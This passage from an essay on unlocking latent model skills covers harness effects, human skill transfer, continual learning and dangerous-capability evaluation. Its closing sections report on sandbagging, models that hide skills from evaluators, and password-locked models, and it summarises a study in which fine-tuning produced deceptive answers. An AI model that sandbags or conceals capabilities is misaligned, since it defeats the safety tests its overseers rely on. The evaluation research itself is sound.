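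OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the problem in July, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI says it trains its models with both features, so the official harness was an unfamiliar setting for them.

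The adapter behind Astra's 99.9% contains no rules, maps or strategies for the games. It preserves only information from the game so far and Astra's own reasoning about it. By the same test that rules out a dictionary in a translation prompt, the adapter therefore brings out a skill without supplying it. The score also depends on the model, since Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features, although on a different set of games.

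The model matters with the Standard harness as well. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still about 55 points higher than Sol.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep reporting the lower score. It thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under the minimal conditions, where the model must decide for itself what to write down. Astra is evidently worse at keeping notes than at playing the games, and the 62.7% score measures both skills together. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do in a product because, as TNW notes, any developer can use the features behind it.

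Other harnesses add more than memory. One called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra built a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A harness that included a finished maze solver would give the model a strategy, while an empty workspace for code does not. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is the vendor's own figure, and readers would need to know what the harness contains before crediting the model with the difference.

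These results are compatible with METR's. A harness that discards something the model relies on can hide most of the model's skill, but once the model has what it needs, further additions may improve results little. If so, we should not expect a large gain from every new harness. The games are also an easy case in some respects. They are new to the player, but ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work.

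*GDPevo* (2026) describes a test designed to show whether an agent carries over what it has learned from one set of business tasks to another. Each of the test's 24 groups has five training tasks and five test tasks in the same simulated business. The designers spread the rules of that business across the training tasks and recombine them in the test tasks. If a single training task demonstrated the whole procedure, the agent could succeed by copying it. The two sets still need to share rules, because otherwise the agent would have nothing to carry over and its failure would be uninformative. Such recombination proved hard for a 7-billion-parameter model on OMEGA's mathematics problems.

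### What expensive post-training buys

Developers also run long reinforcement learning on particular kinds of work, in software environments that somebody has to build, even though cheap steps bring out so much. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. But these figures leave out human labor and cover methods from 2023 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the cost of training an agent in environments where people must write the tasks, build the tools and check the grading.

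Such spending may mean that cheap elicitation isn't enough for this work. The code numbers support this reading, because a company's products, customers and internal rules are also facts that a model can't infer. So does the experiment in which small adapters learned the wording of multi-step procedures but carried them out badly. METR's additions to GPT-4 achieved much less than OpenAI's post-training, though we don't know what that post-training cost.

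Alternatively, the model may already be able to do the work sometimes, and developers may be paying to make it reliable. Over 100 independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing without an error from 37% to 90%. That improvement would probably determine whether a customer pays for the agent.

Training can also replace a running cost. Suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent and a scaffold that makes the model reliable raises this to 80 cents, in line with the running cost of LATS. A $500,000 training run that achieved the same reliability without the scaffold would pay for itself after about 630,000 answers, even if it added no new capabilities.

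Large budgets therefore don't settle which reading is right, since we would expect them under both. It is more informative to test the model before the expensive training, in a harness that suits it and with all the necessary facts provided. If it sometimes completes a task by sound methods, the training is probably making it more reliable at that task. If it never does, even after light training, there is a stronger case that the expensive training teaches it something new. The answer could differ between tasks within one job, as it did between facts in the medical catalog.

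## How well do people carry a skill into a new setting?

Like models, people often fail to use a skill when a task looks unfamiliar. Psychologists have studied transfer, the effect of learning in one situation on performance in another, for more than a century. They have found less of it than one might expect, but how much they find depends heavily on the test.

### Practice and shared elements

In the nineteenth century, a common argument for teaching Latin and geometry was that they strengthened memory and attention for every other subject, as exercise strengthens a muscle. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* by measuring how well people did on several tasks before and after training on a closely related one.

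The first part of the study had six participants. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and found out the true area after each guess. They became more accurate after one or two thousand guesses. With one exception, they improved less at judging other shapes than at judging shapes like the ones they had practiced on. Some participants didn't improve at all on the test tasks.

The researchers concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements. They thought that even judging areas of 41 and 42 square centimeters might be separate skills, because one person's typical error was 6.2 square centimeters for the smaller area and 3.1 for the larger. Each of those figures comes from ten guesses, but similar jumps appeared in most of the data they analyzed.

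The one exception was a person who had apparently noticed a tendency to guess too low and formed a habit of correcting for it, which helped with every shape. Thorndike and Woodworth counted this habit as a shared element. But if habits and ideas count as elements, one can find a shared element after almost any successful transfer, so the theory rules out very little.

*Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes an early challenge from the psychologist Charles Judd, who had boys throw darts at an underwater target in 1908. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target was not where it seemed to be. Judd explained this to half the boys before they started, which at first made no significant difference. When he changed the depth of the water, the boys who knew the principle did better. If the principle also counts as a shared element, then transfer depends on whether the learner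 has grasped what two tasks have in common, not on how alike they look.

### The fortress and the tumor

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle called the radiation problem to study whether people recognize a common principle for themselves. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. In one experiment, 8% of people thought of this without help, and in another, nobody did.

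Other participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road to the fortress would explode under a large force but not under a small one. He therefore divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together.

In one experiment, participants memorized the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, took a short break, and worked on the radiation problem. Of the 15 people who got no hint, 3 (20%) found the solution, and the researchers suspect that only one of them had used the story. Another 12 people got a hint, and 11 (92%) succeeded. In a later experiment, participants memorized only the fortress story. Of those 37 people, 43% found the solution before they got a hint, and 76% had found it by the end.

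The hint said only that one of the stories might help, without saying which one or how it related to the tumor problem. The groups with and without the hint recalled about the same amount of the fortress story, averaging 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. So the people without the hint had the information they needed and could probably have applied it, but didn't notice that it was relevant.

The hint still gave people more help than it seems to, because it narrowed the search to three stories. Gick and Holyoak point out that in ordinary life almost anything in memory might be useful, and nobody could check it all.

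Even people who notice that a story is relevant can have trouble adapting its solution. In another experiment, everyone knew that the story might help and was free to reread it. Of those who read the fortress story, 76% found at least a partial version of the solution. Only 49% succeeded after reading a second story, in which the same general divided his army in the same way, but for a parade that the whole country could see. The fortress story's solution was evidently easier to adapt because the general's problem was more like the one they had to solve.

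These were small groups of students working on a single puzzle, but the main result has held up. In Pedone and colleagues' (2001) summary of the usual pattern, about 10% of people solve the puzzle without the story, about 30% solve it with the story, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that the hint significantly improved performance.

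### Arithmetic at the market and in school

The students had known the fortress story for only a few minutes, so a skill people use every day might transfer more easily. *Mathematics in the streets and in schools* (Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) tested this with five Brazilian street vendors whose average age was 11. At their stalls, the children got at least 98% of the arithmetic right. On a school-style test with the same problems, they averaged 74%.

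In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in India on a much larger scale. They surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 children at nearby schools who had no selling experience. Researchers posing as customers bought awkward quantities from the working children. A researcher might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the total (37 rupees) and the change (163 rupees).

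The table shows results from the first two rounds of the study. The schoolchildren sold goods in a pretend market, and all the children got a second try at any purchase they got wrong.

| Task | Working children, Kolkata (201) | Working children, Delhi (400) | Schoolchildren, Delhi (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three market purchases | 95–98% | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Written subtraction | 54% | 51% | 76% |
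| Written long division | 32% | 15% | 56% |

The low division scores are perhaps the least surprising, because a seller mostly multiplies, adds and subtracts. Subtraction is a fairer comparison. Nearly all the working children could handle a sale, but only about half could subtract two-digit numbers on paper.

The schoolchildren had pen, paper and unlimited time in this pretend market. In a later round with a time limit and no paper, 10% of them gave the correct change, while 85% of the working children got both the total and the change right in real sales. Banerjee and colleagues also gave both groups a school-style word problem about a boy who buys two vegetables with 200 rupees. On the first try, 36% of the working children worked out how much money he had left, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren.

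However, the children weren't allowed to write anything down for this problem either, which put the schoolchildren at a disadvantage because they had used pen and paper 96% of the time on the written test. With paper and no time limit, the schoolchildren in the earlier round answered 96% of hypothetical market questions correctly, while the working children averaged 76%. Much of the gap between the groups therefore seems to come from the difference between mental and written arithmetic, not between concrete and abstract problems.

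The study's best test of concreteness used the same numbers in concrete and abstract problems. Working children answered 72% of the concrete problems correctly and 64% of the abstract ones. Schoolchildren did slightly better on the abstract problems, with 78% correct against 73%. A concrete setting therefore helped the working children and slightly hurt the schoolchildren, but the effect was much smaller than the headline results suggest.

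The two groups also calculated differently. Many working children simplified 11 × 43 by multiplying 10 × 43 and adding another 43. Some schoolchildren turned 24 × 8 into a sum of eight 24s, or even counted tally marks. Neither group's methods are much use in the other setting, since most schoolchildren would be too slow for a customer and rounding doesn't help much with long division.

Hints had helped with the radiation problem, but here, suggesting a market setting for an abstract problem or suggesting rounding brought no significant improvement. Cash incentives and attempts to reduce stress didn't help either. The children may not have mastered the methods that the other setting called for, in which case no reminder could have helped.

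Other evidence suggests that some transfer occurs. Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* found that young candy sellers used their street methods on school problems, and that those who went to school made limited use of school mathematics when selling.

### What makes transfer near or far

Psychologists call it near transfer when people apply a skill in a setting similar to the one where they learned it, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of a familiar car. In far transfer, the two settings seem unrelated, as when a chess player applies a principle from chess to business. But settings can be similar in some respects and different in others. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argues that researchers have disagreed about transfer for a century partly because they were comparing different things, and proposes nine dimensions for describing each case.

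Three of the dimensions concern what a person transfers, and six concern the change of setting. Here is roughly how they apply to the two main examples above.

| Dimension | Fortress story to radiation problem | Market stall to written school test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | a general principle | methods of mental arithmetic |
| Performance change | finding a particular solution | getting the right answer |
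| Memory demands | seeing that the story is relevant | choosing and carrying out a method |
| Knowledge domain | warfare to medicine | arithmetic in both |
| Physical context | the same room | at or near the stall |
| Temporal context | minutes apart | soon after a sale |
| Functional context | memory exercise to problem solving | earning money to taking a test |
| Social context | a small group in both | customer to researcher |
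| Modality | written in both | mostly spoken to written |

The radiation problem differs from the story in subject but in little else. The school test is still arithmetic, but the work has a different purpose and form. To say which of the two is the farther transfer, we would have to decide how much each dimension matters, and Barnett and Ceci don't think it makes sense to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

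Research on cognitive training tests whether exercises in memory or attention improve other abilities. Some of it trains executive functions, the skills people use to hold information in mind, resist distraction and switch between tasks. A meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies of these skills, found clear gains on tasks similar to the training but no significant gains on tasks that were very different. Training may not carry over even to a closely related skill. *Does Multi-Component Strategy Training Improve Calculation Fluency* reports that teaching addition strategies to elementary school children who struggled with arithmetic did not improve their subtraction.

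Other reviews are more positive. Scherer and colleagues (2019) found that learning to program computers brought benefits beyond programming, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) found that more schooling raised intelligence scores. These results need not contradict the others, because years of varied lessons may have effects that a short course of memory exercises can't. Comparing trained people with a group that did nothing can also make training look more effective than it is, because people who know they were trained may expect to do better and try harder.

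Detterman (1993) is the most skeptical, arguing that people rarely transfer what they learn. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* notes that others think transfer is everywhere if one knows where to look.

### Learning the new task faster

In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz trace some of the failures to the way researchers test for transfer. In a typical experiment, people have to solve the new problem alone. They can't look anything up, ask a colleague, try an idea and get feedback, or revise their work. Bransford and Schwartz call this "sequestered problem solving". They propose also measuring "preparation for future learning", by letting people learn during the test and seeing how much their earlier experience helps them do so.

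Suppose two groups both score 10% on a new task at first. After an hour with the same instructions, the group with relevant experience scores 80% and the other scores 40%. A test given only at the start would show no transfer, even though the experience doubled the score after an hour. In slides for a talk, Schwartz illustrates this with Harvard students and high school students who have to explain what causes the seasons, first without help and then after a day to learn the answer. But such groups differ in much more than their past lessons, so a good experiment would randomly assign people to the earlier experience.

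Thorndike and Woodworth wrote in 1901 that training might not improve people's performance on a second task but might still help them improve at it faster. They acknowledged that their experiments measured only performance. Judd's result fits this idea, since knowing about refraction made no difference until the boys had to adjust to a new depth.

The Indian data allow a rough check on whether market experience prepares children to learn school arithmetic. Only 13% of the working children in Kolkata had left school before the end of fourth grade, when Indian schools teach division, so most were still in school when it was taught. If their skill with numbers had made those lessons much easier, they should have done better than other children. But 32% of them could do long division, compared with 29% of fifth graders in rural West Bengal, and in Delhi the figure was 15% for working children,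 compared with a published 18% for the city. Market experience may not have helped, or work may have made the children miss too many lessons for the benefit to show.

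## Where does the comparison with human skill transfer break down?

People often compare post-training with the first days in a new job. Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. A capable person can learn a new job from brief instruction.
2. A pretrained model has broad ability, as a capable person does.
3. Light post-training does for the model what instruction does for the person.
4. So light post-training should fit the model for new jobs.

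The comparison gets several things right. Its main weakness is that it treats a job as something a person learns once, at the beginning.

### Where the comparison holds

A hint helps a person use information they already have, much as a better prompt helps a model. A hint helped students apply the fortress story to the tumor problem, and repeating the prompt helped Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite find the 25th name on a list.

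People and models also both struggle when a familiar problem looks different. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in current models with 20 text games. They invented the rules, so pretraining could hardly have covered them. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players must discover such rules over five or ten rounds, called episodes. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same.

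These surface changes slowed some models' improvement much more than others'. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the details stayed the same, but by only 2.2 when they changed. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 4.1 and 3.5. In a game with a series of bosses, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

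How quickly a person or a model learns something is a clue to what they learned earlier. Bransford and Schwartz proposed using learning speed to detect transfer in people. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's Llama model learned medical codes faster if it had sometimes got them right before training.

### A new employee keeps learning

Brief instruction is often not enough for a capable person to learn a job. New employees often aren't very useful for the first few months. Instruction gets them started, but they learn much of the job by doing it.

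A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed, so it lacks continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience. Dwarkesh Patel called this a "huge huge problem" in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, which he hosts. He had spent more than 100 hours building language-model tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated the models' work 5 out of 10. His human editors had become very good by noticing what he and the audience liked. The models had no comparable way to improve, so he still hired people.

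Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At a student's first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play from those instructions alone. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become. Models do learn within a session, and their suggestions improved after Patel rewrote a bad paragraph himself. But they lose this understanding when the session ends, and can lose some of it sooner if a summary replaces the earlier part of a long session. Patel reports that Claude Code would often undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

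If Patel is right, light training can at most make a model good at a job on its first day. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, made a related point in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines a future AI as a brilliant 15-year-old who has yet to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, so its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

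### Can a long context replace learning at work?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Patel in February 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that broad training and a long context might be enough. Training on many tasks gives a model skills in advance, and the model can then read whatever a particular job requires. He described learning within the context as similar to human learning on the job, but somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. A programmer may take six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read it into its context. Amodei also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning itself within a year or two.

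Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code already records much of what a newcomer has to learn. An editor's sense of an employer's taste may not be written down anywhere. Context length is another difficulty. Amodei spoke of contexts of a million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person can read a million words in about 67 hours, or eight working days. Six months of full-time reading would cover about 15 million.

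Two replies to Patel's essay defended further training. Ryan Greenblatt, the first author of the password-lock study, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, as reinforcement learning does. He considers models worse at judging their own work and slower to learn from each attempt, but sees these as differences of degree. He also thinks simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, which comes close to saying that light training can prepare a model for a job. *AI 2027*, a forecast co-written by the other respondent, describes developers adding a fine-tuning run on new data, including data from real work, weekly and eventually daily.

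### What tests in 2026 found

Patel's claim that users are stuck with a model's initial abilities is now too strong. When Opus 5 played Li and colleagues' games and kept nothing between episodes, its scores fell slightly over time. With the same parameters in OpenCode, a harness with file tools and access to earlier episodes, its scores rose by 21 points between the first and last few episodes.

Progress was harder to achieve on tasks closer to real work. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much models from early 2026 benefited from experience in six areas, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. They ran each system with and without its memory of earlier problems and calculated

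gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

The gain from memory is measured as a share of the largest possible improvement, so a system that scores 20 out of 100 without memory and 40 with it has a gain of 20/80, or 25%. The best system's gain was 25.4%. This doesn't mean that it learns a quarter as well as people, because people might not reach the maximum score either. In one task, systems had to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, using as few queries as possible. Halfway through, the tables were renamed, so some of what the systems had learned was out of date. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes despite feedback.

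The best system kept the whole conversation in its context, which supports part of Amodei's reply, but the evidence that this works better than memory software is mixed. With GPT-5.4, the gain was 20.1% for plain context and 20.2% for a memory system called Mem0. In Li and colleagues' games, keeping complete records worked better for the model Kimi K3 than methods that turned experience into rules or lessons, but with Opus 5, two of those methods reached higher peak scores than complete records.

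A long context also helps only if the model can use what it reads. *CL-bench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its similar name, tests whether models can learn something new from supplied text and apply it. The best model tested, GPT-5.1 from 2025, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Newer models may do better.

Patel's worry about summaries has held up fairly well. In a game about making gems, one method responded to a single failed combination by rewriting Opus 5's prompt to tell it to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. A complete record would have kept the evidence needed to correct this rule. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, describes an experiment in which a model kept consolidating its notes. The notes helped at first, but eventually the model did worse than it would have with no memory.

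A model may fail a task even when it has stored a solution. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave Mistral Large 97 customer-service tasks for a bank and repeated each task four times. When the model was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of a version without memory. When the researchers also showed it the correct actions after each failure, and it wrote a rule for next time, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. But with this help, the model still solved only 22 of the 84 tasks that the version without memory never solved, although it had seen their solutions before repeating them. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory software, which is a reason for caution about the gains.

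*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is more like starting a new job. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next, where it needs what it learned earlier. The best system cleared 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. These two figures don't show whether the system got better or worse with experience, especially if the later levels are harder. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would get similar results, clearing about 46% of the levels and finishing about 24% of the tasks.

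The results only partly support the idea that larger-scale training will close the gap. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in the same harness and improved slightly more between early and late episodes. But Gemini 3.7 Flash scored well below the older Gemini 3.5 Flash and improved less. None of these tests lasted nearly as long as six months on the job. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that continual learning doesn't strictly require constantly updating a model's parameters, but acknowledges that current agents can't reliably improve over long deployments. Greenblatt's alternative, repeated training on the model's own work, is still an open question because neither Li and colleagues nor Asawa and colleagues tested parameter updates.

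### Two students

A pretrained model also acquires its broad ability differently from a person. Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men thought the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and generate more. He suspects that developers also choose training tasks that resemble benchmarks, which could help explain why models do better on tests than on practical work.

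The example shows why a high score means less after so much practice. With a model, we often don't know how much of the practice resembled the test, as with Qwen and the school mathematics problems. The example doesn't show that long practice does harm, because the second student must have brought some advantage to those 100 hours. When Patel asked what the advantage was, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor.

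Sutskever goes further and says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Evolution might explain why a teenager can drive after ten hours of practice, since good vision and movement helped our ancestors for millions of years. But it can't easily explain how people learn mathematics or programming, which are much more recent. He concludes that people probably have a better general way of learning.

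Amodei agrees that there is a puzzle, because models train on trillions of tokens, and a person who read or heard 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in only about 220 million words. But a model starts from random numbers, while a human brain already has a good deal of structure at birth. Amodei therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning. On this view, a fairer comparison would give a pretrained model and a person the same unfamiliar task.

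Li and colleagues' games come close to such a comparison. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The table shows average results across all the games, with improvement measured between the first and last few episodes.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
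| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Opus 5 with no memory between episodes | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

The best student beat every model on best score, but this compares the top performer among 21 to 30 people with a model's average over three runs. The average student's best score can't have been higher than 75.1, the figure for the top five, so Opus 5.5 and Astra beat the average student. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models generalize dramatically worse than people. Still, text games probably suit language models, and agents could write programs to work out hidden rules.

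The strongest students explored more than the agents. After a disappointing episode, the top three students set a personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The agents more often repeated a strategy that had partly worked. In one run, Opus 5 concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible to make, and it kept making the kinds it had already made.

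### Judging one's own work

Light training resembles human instruction less closely when nobody can judge whether the work is good. Sutskever points out that a teenager learning to drive senses immediately how badly it is going. He calls this sense a value function, the reinforcement learning term for an estimate of how well things are going before the final result. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns only after its answer is finished and graded, while supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations. Sutskever thinks training can achieve the same results without a value function, but more slowly.

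Models can detect some of their own errors, as Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence suggested. But a model's agreement with itself can be a poor training signal, as when Wang and Heckel's model learned to answer "appendicitis" almost every time. The new tests of learning from experience reveal little about this problem, because the games, database questions and banking tasks all supply a score or a verdict.

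People aren't always good judges of their own work either. Patel mentions a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. The human advantage is probably greatest in tasks such as driving, where mistakes quickly become obvious.

### What else a lesson changes

An editor who learns an employer's preferences doesn't normally become worse at arithmetic, but training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Tablan and colleagues list this risk among the drawbacks of updating a deployed model, along with having to repeat evaluations and safety checks after every update.

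Even light training caused such losses in the Llama model trained on gene codes and the Qwen model trained to find security flaws. Some apparent losses may be reversible, since Jain and colleagues' letter-counting model still had its old skill, hidden by the new one.

Training can also spread habits far beyond the task. Krishna and colleagues' model carried over to other tasks the mix of answers it usually gave for product reviews. A person who labels reviews would normally understand that the mix applies only to those reviews.

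In a more worrying case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant inserting security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the examples as well as how to write insecure code.

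An adapter makes such damage easier to undo, because a developer can remove it. Developers can also keep a separate adapter for each job, but what the model learns in one job then doesn't automatically help it in another. Written memory also has side effects, even though it doesn't change the model's parameters. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule learned from one kind of programming error can enter the prompts for other kinds of error through a shared memory.

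### One lesson, many copies

The comparison understates how easily a skill can spread between models. A company has to teach each new employee separately, but a developer can copy an adapter or a memory file to every instance of a model. Patel has doubts about current systems, but he thinks this ability to copy could eventually make continual learning extremely powerful, because instances working in different jobs could pool what they learn.

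Some evidence suggests that written lessons can pass even between different models. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when Tablan and colleagues let it read the memory Claude Sonnet 5 had built up on the banking tasks. Sonnet 5 gained about 7 points from Mistral's memory. Both models had worked on the same tasks, though. Combining lessons from thousands of different jobs would be much harder, since some would conflict and a false rule would spread as easily as a true one.

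Copying can also compensate for slow learning, as Greenblatt notes. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as many examples as a person to learn a task. If 10,000 copies then do that task, training the model took a tenth as many examples as teaching 10,000 people would. This works well for a skill that many employers need, such as preparing tax returns. It helps much less with one employer's taste in video clips, because few copies would use that training.

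## How should capability tests allow for skills that cheap training could unlock?

An adapter that unlocks a dangerous skill is as easy to copy as a harmless one. Developers test models for dangerous skills before release. When evaluators can't get a model to perform such a skill, they would like to conclude that nobody with modest means will get it to do so either, but that conclusion needs three premises.

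- Effort: the evaluators tried at least as hard as any outsider will, with methods that are at least as good.
- Data: they had demonstrations or grading as good as an outsider could get.
- Generalization: a model that fails the test tasks will also fail the real task, which evaluators often can't safely try.

Any of these can be false. Evaluators who ran GPT-6 Astra only with ARC Prize's Standard harness would have underrated its skill at the games. Training on a weak model's answers often left password-locked models far below their hidden skill. Demonstrations of other tasks barely helped Oak, the model that hid its skill at computer-security challenges.

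A failure to elicit a skill is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers state their budget. If they report that they failed with 1,000 good demonstrations and $10,000 of computing, others can compare that with what an attacker could afford.

### Standing in for an attacker

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, treats a capability evaluation as an attempt to put an upper limit on some measure of harm, such as the number of hidden security holes a model inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators choose the measure, build test tasks that are similar to the real ones or easier, push the model's performance on them as high as they can, and extrapolate to the real setting.

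The limit has to cover two dangers. People might adapt the model for harmful purposes, or the model might do something in use that it never did in the tests. For the first, testers stand in for the attackers. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try. For the second, evaluators build a version of the model that behaves at least as badly as the real one might.

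Comparing the testers with lone attackers works only while methods stay the same, but fine-tuning methods and scaffolds keep improving, and no team can match everyone who does machine learning research. Redwood proposes forecasting the improvements and repeating the tests as they arrive, since the testers can read the same publications as the attackers. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the limit has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet, as well as any adapters that better-equipped people publish.

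### Prompting a model that doesn't refuse

The more convenient way to elicit skills is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to follow all instructions, including harmful ones. Evaluators can use the same version to test many skills. Redwood argues that to trust the result, evaluators should list the reasons the model might underperform, show that the helpful-only training removed most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely.

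A model's aversion to harmful tasks is fairly easy to train away, because it shows up on many tasks and the training can include some of them. A model that imitates people may also underperform on tasks where it would do better with a method no person would use. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the hardest case because a model might do it only on the few tasks that matter most, which the training may never include.

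Redwood suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. The model may be unable to think of the strategy, its scores may fit the trend from smaller models, and it may do better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models usually do. Redwood judged that the models of the time could barely reason in this way, but that argument weakens as models get stronger. The other two kinds of evidence rely on the idea that low scores stand out if a model sandbags on a few tasks, while ordinary training is likely to remove the habit if it sandbags on many. But low scores stand out only if evaluators know what to expect, and nobody knows how well a model should do at, say, fooling a probe that reads its internal values.

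Even when a model isn't sandbagging, prompting is a poor way to estimate what an attacker could get from it by fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues found prompting unreliable on locked models that training on a single demonstration fully unlocked.

### Fine-tuning for one skill

The alternative is to train the model on the dangerous skill itself, using some tasks for training and others for the test. The argument also requires that a model which underperforms on the test tasks underperforms on the training tasks too, and that training then removes this behavior.

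The first claim is doubtful when tasks are few. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of being left out of training and appearing only in the test. If the training tasks resemble the test more closely, the training may teach the skill rather than unlock it. A model may also be able to tell a human demonstration from its own writing, so it could imitate the demonstration faithfully and still underperform when it writes for itself.

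The second claim requires a training signal that penalizes underperformance. Demonstrations from human experts hold a model back if it could do the task better than they can. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so copying the humans could make them worse. Greenblatt and colleagues saw something similar when reference critiques of faulty code failed to unlock a model, although critiques like the model's own unlocked it easily. Training on graded attempts avoids this problem, but a model could deliberately not try the strategies that work. Redwood thinks people could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try.

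Rare sandbagging may survive training simply because fixing a model's underperformance on one training task in 1,000 hardly changes its average loss. That task may still be the one that matters. A model might also learn a job by reading its own notes for a month, even though developers can't train it over such long periods. In that case, no amount of fine-tuning would show evaluators what it can do.

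Redwood sees tests on deliberately locked models as the best check on all this. A familiar worry is that such locks are artificial. Another problem is that researchers can only hide a skill they have already brought out. A method's success on locked models is therefore good evidence that it works on known skills, but much weaker evidence that it works on skills nobody has yet seen.

### Forecasting a skill before it appears

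Fine-tuning can also give early warning of what larger models will do. On some tasks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain strength. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models pass this point at a lower strength than prompted ones, and that more fine-tuning examples lower it further. They used this pattern to predict how strong a prompted model would have to be to do better than guessing.

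They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, which is lower for stronger models, and described its score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

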